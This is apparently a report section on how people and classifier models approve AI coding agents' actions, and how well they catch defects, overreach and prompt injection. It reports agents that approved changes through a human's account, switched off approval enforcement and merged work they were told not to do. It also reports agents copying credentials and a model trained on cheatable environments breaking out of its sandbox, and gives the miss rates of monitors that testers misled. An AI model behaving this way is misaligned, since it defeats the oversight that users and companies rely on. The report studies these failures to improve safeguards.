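Someone who approves actions one at a time judges each step instead of a finished product. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this using web pages with manipulative designs, such as consent boxes ticked in advance. Each of 22 people had 16 tasks, one for each type of design. They did eight themselves. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and could either let it continue or abandon the task.

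Averaged across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 85% of the time when overseeing the agent and 72% of the time on their own. Overseers did better on 10 designs, equally well on 4 and worse on 2. Tang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, counting the 4 ties as improvements.

Some of the credit belongs to the agent. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and paused to ask the user about the other five. The overseers avoided those five only 54% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the rest. That was still better than the 33% they managed without the agent, but it means the agent handled the easy cases and left the hard ones to the person.

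Overseers also often avoided manipulations they had not identified, because many stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This habit is useful when approving changes, though it means less work gets finished.

Watching the agent narrowed people's attention to the path it had chosen. People overseeing it reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Thirteen of the 22 people said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so the figures for individual designs are rough.

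Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied an assistant that goes further than its user asked. The 113 participants did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated day in which the assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's requests. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Those who decided only on actions that an AI model had flagged blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules in advance blocked about 40%.

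The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to make decisions. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to review most of the overreaching actions, and they approved 67% of those. The group that decided on every action approved only 40%. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. All three groups felt about equally in control.

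The people who decided on every action did better than their overall result suggests. That result counts as overreach an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task needed. So people can often tell wanted from unwanted actions when the screen describes each one in plain language, but people reviewing code seldom get such descriptions.

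### Judging specifications and security

A company might have people check a short specification instead of reading code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether this is easier. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, so it works as a small specification. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, about half of which were wrong, and asked whether each assertion was correct.

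The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected by chance. They were equally confident about both. For one function, 92% of those shown the correct assertion accepted it, but only 10% of those shown the incorrect one noticed the error.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 10 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and that the engineers who approve changes make errors at the same rates as these programmers did when judging assertions. The engineers would flag about 5 of the harmful changes and about 2,600 good ones. After so many false alarms, they would have good reason to discount their own doubts.

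The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the programmers did not know the functions beforehand. Even so, the result is another reason for the payments company to write its own specifications.

Security problems that nobody has mentioned are even harder to catch. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers programmed with an AI assistant. Only two developers caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One immediately saw that the code failed to check who was asking to change a user's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any other concerns. The other 12 developers either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

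### Automation bias

These results may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Psychologists have long studied it in aircraft cockpits. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong automated instruction, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. In their flight simulations, crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training people about the bias reduced errors of commission but not omission.

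A silent defect can lead to an error of omission, because the automatic checks pass and the reviewer has no warning to look further. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that people become less watchful after each success. Participants dealt with a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a blatant one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

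Another experiment suggests that reviewers do not simply relax when they think a machine wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, with some passages labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no more thorough reading. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped them find faults.

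Incorrect code may also be hard to recognise, whoever wrote it. Kaufman and Murali suggest both explanations. Programmers in their study took an average of 123 seconds to identify a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. The shorter time could mean that they trusted the assertion too quickly or that they never saw the problem.

### When harmful changes are rare

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

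Later experiments by Wolfe and others found that people's eyesight and skill stay the same but they become more willing to answer "nothing there". Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged the effect because it largely disappeared in their experiment when people could correct a hasty answer. Further work found that it persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers.

Professionals also miss more cases when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists from the service read the same images in a session where half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%.

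Unlike someone doing this kind of search, an engineer reviewing code spends minutes or hours on a change, can go back over it, and has no fixed picture of what a harmful change looks like. But harmful changes are rare, and an engineer who misses one may never find out. Both conditions encourage people to answer "nothing there." Users of Anthropic's coding agent already approve about 93% of its permission requests.

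None of the experiments on agents and code described here varied how common the defects were, but a rough calculation shows how much rarity could matter. Suppose the engineer in the earlier illustration missed 2 of 10 harmful changes in a test where half the changes were harmful. If rarity increased the odds of a miss as much as it did for the radiologists, the engineer would miss about 4 of 10 in ordinary work. If it increased them as much as in the luggage experiment, the engineer would miss about 6 of 10.

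The rarity of bad changes would make every reviewer in the same queue more likely to miss them, which limits the value of a second approval.

### Whether a second person helps

Hospitals have used second approvals for decades. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing what the first one found. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second.

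Adding a second checker seems to reduce errors less than it would if the two checks were independent. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two. If nothing else differed, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors that the first would have let through. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small an improvement mattered to patients.

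Another, more hopeful trial randomly assigned 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses to single-check or double-check drugs in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked found the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 who single-checked. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, and most pairs in both groups missed the errors.

Results from ordinary practice are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), most nurses did the required checks but seldom independently, and non-independent checks made little difference to errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, according to IVTeam's *Double checking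 and medication administration errors full text*.

Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses chose to double-check without being required to. People may check better when they choose to, or more careful nurses may choose to check more often.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a systematic review of this research found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* goes further, calling double-checking ineffective as nurses carry it out. The more cautious wording is better supported, because many of the studies did not record whether the checks were independent.

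*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that could still be corrected when the nurses came to double-check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not see that it was wrong. Adding a second person can also make the first less careful, since each may assume that the other will catch any mistake.

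*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip it. It also notes that a completed record does not prove that anyone checked independently.

GitHub's rule that a second person must approve an agent's change has the same weakness. The payments company would probably benefit more from the rule if the second engineer examined the code before reading the proposer's description or the first engineer's comments. This follows from the medical evidence, but the software experiments described here did not test it.

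### Attention, expertise and evidence

Reviewers in these experiments failed for three reasons. Some did not look carefully enough, some did not know enough to judge what they saw, and some had nothing on the screen that would have revealed the problem. Fixing one of these causes may not help with the others.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that most attempts to correct the low-prevalence effect failed, but a short period of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked. Participants then kept up their standard for a while when targets became rare. A company could try something similar by adding known defects to the review queue and telling engineers afterwards which ones they had missed.

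Feedback may help with code too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they dealt with rose from 28% to 51%. Participants had also had more practice by then, so feedback may not explain the whole increase. They checked about as much as before, but more of their checking targeted the right risk, and they understood the results better.

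Asking people fewer questions, a popular remedy for approval fatigue, did not improve decisions in Yan's experiment. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 for people who wrote rules, but those people blocked less overreach. The decisions took only a couple of minutes in total, so the experiment could not show what happens to someone who has been approving requests all day.

Evidence on whether expertise helps reviewers is mixed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated beginners dealt with 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced programmers with 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Kaufman and Murali, with a larger sample, found no sign that experience or knowledge of Python improved people's judgement of assertions.

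Researchers have also tried to make up for missing expertise with explanations, with poor results. In Kaufman and Murali's study, comments describing what an assertion did not help programmers overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers judged less accurately than with an exact comment and were more confident than with no comment.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant increased the mental workload of people trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. They had to check the assistant's output as well as understand the code. A company can instead have a second model make some of the judgements, but that model can also be wrong.

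Of the reasons reviewers miss defects, lack of evidence looks like the most promising one to tackle. When participants in *Looks Fine to Me* produced evidence that exposed a silent defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. Participants who knew how to produce that evidence may also have been better at reading it, so others might not do as well if they were given it. But participants also readily identified blatant defects, when failed checks gave them the evidence.

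Giving reviewers more information does not always give them more useful evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors, so people must supervise it while it works. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues show in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that this is difficult. In their first study, 12 people used a web agent that displayed its plan, every action and screenshots, and they found the display long and tiring to review. On one task, comparing the price of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

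The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, though the study could have been too small to detect a modest improvement. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, which suggests that they judged the method instead of checking the result.

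Reviewers may find concrete examples easier to use than accounts of what the agent did. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) found that people reported less mental effort evaluating AI-written code when the system also showed them tests. For the fix to the double charge, a test in which one customer buys two identical tickets would let any engineer see the problem, but somebody has to think of that test.

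### Proposers that try to deceive

Almost none of this evidence involves a proposer trying to fool the reviewer. In Tang and colleagues' study, the manipulation came from the website, not the agent. Yan's assistant overstepped, but it accurately described what each request would do. The defects in the code experiments were either ordinary AI mistakes or faults that researchers planted to look like them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious change in July 2026 did face a real deceiver, but that is a single case.

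The differences between tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest roughly how much a hostile proposer could gain by choosing which type of flaw to introduce. On average, participants missed about 6 of 10 silent defects. If all 10 had been like the timetable defect, they would have missed about 9. If a second, equally skilled reviewer also checked each change, and the two made independent mistakes on any given type of flaw, both would miss about 4 of 10 defects with the experiment's mix of tasks, but more than 8 if all were like the timetable defect. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because only 12 people attempted the timetable task and its true detection rate could be as high as 38%.

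A deceiver could also influence what the reviewer reads about the change. The incomplete comments in Kaufman and Murali's experiment made people less accurate and more confident, even though nobody had designed them to mislead. It is unknown how much worse a deliberately misleading description would be, or whether warning reviewers that the proposer may be hostile would improve detection, and for how long. It is also unknown whether engineers who know their own system well can spot a flaw that a capable model has designed to escape their notice.

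## Approval in daily use: usage records and incidents

In ordinary work, the evidence on approval consists of what people clicked, what they merged and what later went wrong. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but most show only that somebody approved a change, not how closely they looked at it. Researchers who plant faults in an experiment can also tell who missed them, whereas in ordinary work nobody has a list of faults to check approvals against.

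### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before it edited a file, used the network or ran most commands. Users approved 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue.

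The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user will approve nearly all of them too. Let *h* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *c* the share of those that they do refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse anyway, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way. Then:

refusal rate = *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

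Suppose users ought to refuse 1% of requests. A user could refuse 7% overall by catching all of these and turning down 6.1% of the harmless requests, or by catching none and turning down 7.1% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's 93% approval rate is consistent with both. It does rule out the possibility that no user ever reads the requests, because the rate would then be 100%.

Anthropic also compares individual requests with plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but plans could also be rejected more often because each contains many decisions. Someone who independently objected to 3% of decisions would reject about 39% of plans that contained 16 decisions, without examining them any more closely.

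Anthropic got better evidence by showing paid testers a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. They refused it only 13.6% of the time, and less often the more requests they had already answered. Among real sessions with manual approval that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary work.

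Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

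The 93% and 97% therefore describe only the requests that still reached a person. People who find the requests tiresome are probably the most likely to turn them off, so those who still answer them may be more careful than the average user. Users who have turned the requests off no longer make decisions that fatigue could weaken.

### Fewer requests and later interventions

If people get too many approval requests to read properly, one remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent can work within those limits without asking. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut approval requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use. Teams whose work needs more outside connections might see a smaller reduction.

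In theory the remaining requests should be easier to judge, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, as the luggage and mammogram experiments showed. If one request in 100 deserves refusal and the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones, the user has to find one in 16. But Anthropic has not published any measure of whether users judge the remaining requests better, and in Yan's experiment people who received fewer requests blocked less overreach.

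A mistaken approval may also do more damage once there is a sandbox, because most of the remaining requests are to go beyond it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox's limits on each command. Anthropic warns that a tired user's approval can cause this process to run a command without those limits. The first version of Anthropic's office agent had no component that could grant such an exception. If a payments company lets its engineers grant exceptions, its isolation depends on how attentive they are when they grant each one.

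According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, at about 9% of the agent's steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking each step in advance and instead stepping in when the agent goes off track. The figures may also partly reflect who stayed, since people who distrust the tool may give up long before their 750th session.

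This style of supervision suits honest mistakes that show up early and are easy to undo. An engineer who sees the agent start to treat identical charges as duplicates can stop it and correct the draft. Supervision works poorly if the first sign of trouble is that the agent has already sent a password outside the company. A hostile model would also try to appear on track. Anthropic warns that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

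### Who reviews pull requests

The payments company's main gate is the pull request. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from public GitHub projects that at least 100 users had starred, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

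One project has a large influence on these figures. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed the same collection in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* and found that this project had produced 8,913 of the pull requests. If none of those had a recorded review, 47% of the remaining pull requests would lack one.

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing about the same share of each, 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of their comments on agent-written work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written work. A person who writes such an instruction has paid some attention to the pull request, but may not have judged the change as a whole.

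The counts of human review can be too low or too high. Duma and colleagues had to treat a silent approval as no review, because a maintainer who reads a change and says nothing leaves no comment to count. They also counted a bare "looks good to me" as review.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found a larger gap in review between agents and people. Their data included 2,232 pull requests, merged in the summer of 2025, from outsiders who had no right to change the code themselves. People other than the author had reviewed 82.7% of the outsiders' human-written pull requests and 63.6% of their agent-written ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the project's popularity and whether the change included tests. The lower review rate is worrying because outsiders are the people a project has least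 reason to trust.

However, the adjustment did not compare pull requests within the same project, and projects that welcome agents may review everyone's work less. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found opposite results across and within projects for infrastructure code, the files that describe how to set up servers and networks. Overall, projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from undisclosed agents and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same project, the agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones.

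Soualhi and Suleiman also studied agent-written changes that altered both a program and the files used to test or release it. In two data sets, 43% and 56% of these changes were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, typically within about half an hour. If a change alters the tests that check it, passing them is no longer independent evidence that the change works.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.5% of merged agent-written pull requests and 57.6% of merged human-written ones were merged by the same account that submitted them. GitHub's rules for its own agent prevent this.

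### What reviewers accept

Reviewers seem to slow down when security is involved. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 agent-written pull requests that concerned security, such as a fix for a known weakness or a change to how users log in. Among those that maintainers had closed, the median time to a decision was almost four hours, compared with seven minutes for other agent-written pull requests. Maintainers also merged a smaller share of the security pull requests, but most of this difference disappears among pull requests with descriptions of similar length.

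| Length of description | Security-related changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| 70 words or more | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Three quarters of the security-related changes had long descriptions, compared with 29% of the others. With the same mix of description lengths as the others, about 77% of the security-related changes would have been merged, nearly the same share as for other changes. Maintainers may have been reacting mainly to big, complicated proposals, and a hostile proposer could respond by keeping its changes small and its descriptions short.

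Maintainers merged 79.2% of human-written security changes in the same projects. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the lower rate for agents as a sign that maintainers are more cautious about them. The comparison does not adjust for the length of the changes, so the size of agents' submissions may explain part of the gap.

Rejecting more changes helps only if reviewers reject the right ones. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after 675 security-related changes by agents. The scanner raised new alerts for 104 of them. Adding up the paper's results for its five agents shows that new alerts were about as common among the changes that maintainers accepted (51 of 354, or 14%) as among those they rejected (29 of 219, or 13%).

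A scanner alert is not a confirmed flaw, and some maintainers may have had good reason to ignore one. The numbers are also too small to rule out a real difference of a few percentage points. Still, the payments company should not assume that an accepted change is free of flaws a scanner would flag. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a similar finding from 1,210 merged bug fixes, where acceptance was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

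Agents' ordinary work does not look especially dangerous. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests and found no type of security weakness that was clearly more common in the agents' code. Passwords and keys were written directly into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. This is mildly reassuring about honest mistakes, but we can't draw conclusions from it about hijacked or misaligned proposers, because none of these studies could identify which pull requests, if any, came from one.

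Agent-written code may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction.

Much of this evidence dates from 2025, when agents were far less capable. They are probably less likely to make simple mistakes now, and companies use them on a much larger scale. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to current use, but it is still hard to tell from a click whether the reviewer was paying attention.

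### An account is not a person

An approval on GitHub records which account approved which version of the code and when, but not who made the decision. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an agent's account approving changes in only 54 cases, or 0.24% of merged pull requests. In 33 of those cases, a person had already finished reviewing, and an automatic account only carried out the merge. The count misses any agent that works through a person's account.

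In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) shows how many such approvals one company can have. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, and had been running many Claude Code agents at once through a personal GitHub account. To prepare for a security audit, the company had to explain how every change reached its product. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' work.

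Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting routine bot updates. Each had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 of them (27%) had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as one person checking another person's work. An agent had also helped to write at least 57 of those 71 changes.

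Manji made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents but did not record which, so it is unknown how many of the 71 changes were decided by a human. The other 192 changes had approvals from two engineers' accounts. One of those engineers used agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided what to do.

Separation of privilege gives two keys to different people, but at Bashi an agent could use both, and GitHub could not detect this. The payments company could have the same problem if its engineers let agents use their accounts. Barring requesters from approving their own requests would not help, because the agent could approve through a colleague's account. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people.

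Both of Bashi's engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine, although the automatic checks had passed. The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that someone fixed a misleading figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

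This evidence comes from a single company with three engineers, and Manji directed the agents and managed the people who answered the survey. But Manji had little to gain from reporting that the company's approvals were weaker than they looked. Other companies with the same problem would not see it in GitHub's records alone.

### Cases in which approval was absent or avoidable

Bashi's records from before 3 October include more serious failures. The account that the agents used could approve and merge changes, and it could also change the approval rule. Between 28 September and 2 October, partly during an emergency security repair, scripts run by agents switched off enforcement of the rule for individual merges and then restored it, which let 17 changes reach the main code or the live product without prior approval. Someone later approved all but four of them.

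The proposers could therefore avoid approval by turning off the rule that required it. Anderson's panel required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, and this one was not. The emergency may have justified speed, but the people responding to it could have reserved for themselves the power to suspend the rule.

Testing failed as a safeguard during the same emergency. With enforcement off, only a script checked that each change had passed its tests. The script misread the results and recorded four changes as having passed in the company's log, although three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before it went in.

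Written instructions did not reliably limit the agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, and the company found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Again, the agent was able to act without approval. The company later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 of them existed only as text that an agent might not read.

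Enforcement worked much better from 3 October, when the company left it on. GitHub also cancels an approval if the code changes afterwards. From 28 September to 16 October it cancelled approvals on 84 pull requests, and in all but one case someone approved the final version before it was merged. No agent switched the approval rule off in the two weeks from 3 October, but the agents' account could still have done so.

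In other cases, the request for approval came too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people outside Anthropic reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In one, Claude Code activated settings that an outsider had put in a project as soon as the user opened it, before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

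When a request is vague, it can be unclear what the user has approved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents did things their users had not intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another copied an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to models taking more initiative than their users wanted.

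Each user had asked for a task but not for the harmful step. Anthropic does not say whether anyone approved the individual commands, so approval may have been absent or mistaken. The payments company could avoid some of this confusion by requiring a separate approval for anything that deletes data or touches a live system, however the engineer worded the original request.

### Cases in which someone approved the wrong thing

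A person can also approve a harmful action because somebody has deceived them. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee received an email that looked like a colleague asking for help and pasted its instructions into the coding agent, not knowing that they told it to send out secret credentials. The employee had therefore approved the action before the agent proposed anything. Anthropic thinks a human contractor who received the same instructions would have followed them too.

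The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs, but every run used the same instructions, so the result shows how consistently one model followed one request. It is not an estimate of how often employees fall for such emails, because the exercise tricked only one employee. Another approval request might have made the employee look again, but it might also have failed because the employee already believed the task was legitimate.

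After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the harmful instructions in the company's internal chat to discuss them, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The staff added a marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions. A similar discussion at the payments company could expose its own agents to hostile text, particularly if they read whole conversations, as Stripe's do.

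In another case, reviewers dismissed correct warnings. Anthropic trains its models partly in environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns a score. Some environments contain faults that let a model score well by cheating. Automatic monitors look for these faults, and people decide what to do about each warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

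In some cases the human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers again gave mistaken approval, though nobody had tried to deceive them. Anthropic does not say how often this happened or why. A heavy workload or earlier false alarms may have contributed, but this is a guess. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

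These mistakes matter because a model that learns to cheat in training may later be used to propose changes to real systems. To study the danger, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's released models misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments also contributed to incidents in July 2026, when its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It has not established this, but it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

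## Models as approvers

People approve almost everything when they are tired, and some turn approval requests off, which lets every action through. Developers have therefore started giving the decision to a second AI model, which doesn't get tired and doesn't leave an overnight task waiting for an answer.

The gate is still structural in that the action has to wait for a decision. But a model now makes that decision, so safety again depends on whether the company can trust a model. Anthropic counts this kind of check among its model-level defences and accepts that it will sometimes miss things. The text or missing information that misled the proposer could also mislead the approver.

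### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026 and later on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It lets the agent read files and edit anything in the project folder without a check. A classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first quickly decides yes or no and blocks the action if uncertain. The second, slower stage reasons about the actions the first flagged.

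The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as leaking or destroying data, weakening security and bypassing review. It also has to judge what the user authorised. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's tools, because hostile text usually arrives through them. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

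Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced auto mode:

| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic bases its statement that auto mode catches roughly 83% of such actions on the 17% miss rate. That rate comes from only 52 examples, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. It could also be lower in practice, because Anthropic tuned the fast stage on the same examples, and they include only actions that somebody had noticed.

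In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. If 10 of 10,000 actions were overeager, Claude Code's auto mode would stop about 8 of them and also block about 40 harmless actions. These false alarms do little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

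Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. It reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks then fell from 12% to 7% in tests by the safety company Apollo Research.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox and asks for approval when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. Auto-review sends that request to a separate agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this changes who reviews the request but does not widen the sandbox.

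The reviewer receives the conversation and relevant tool results, but not the proposer's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything. It is meant to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials and causing irreversible damage. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it.

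*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

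Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run external code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers thought many of the additional misses were not serious. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real actions.

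OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests in a comparison with users' approvals. Auto-review therefore rarely interrupts work, but the figure is weak evidence of good judgement because the users may have been approving without reading.

Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review, and warn that it is not a defence against a scheming model. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check.

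Neither product checks whether ordinary code edits are correct. The payments agent could write the fix that gives away every second ticket without triggering either, so a person or another system would still have to review the pull request.

### Compared with a tired person or no check

Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the paid testers refused only 13.6%. Its performance did not decline in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed.

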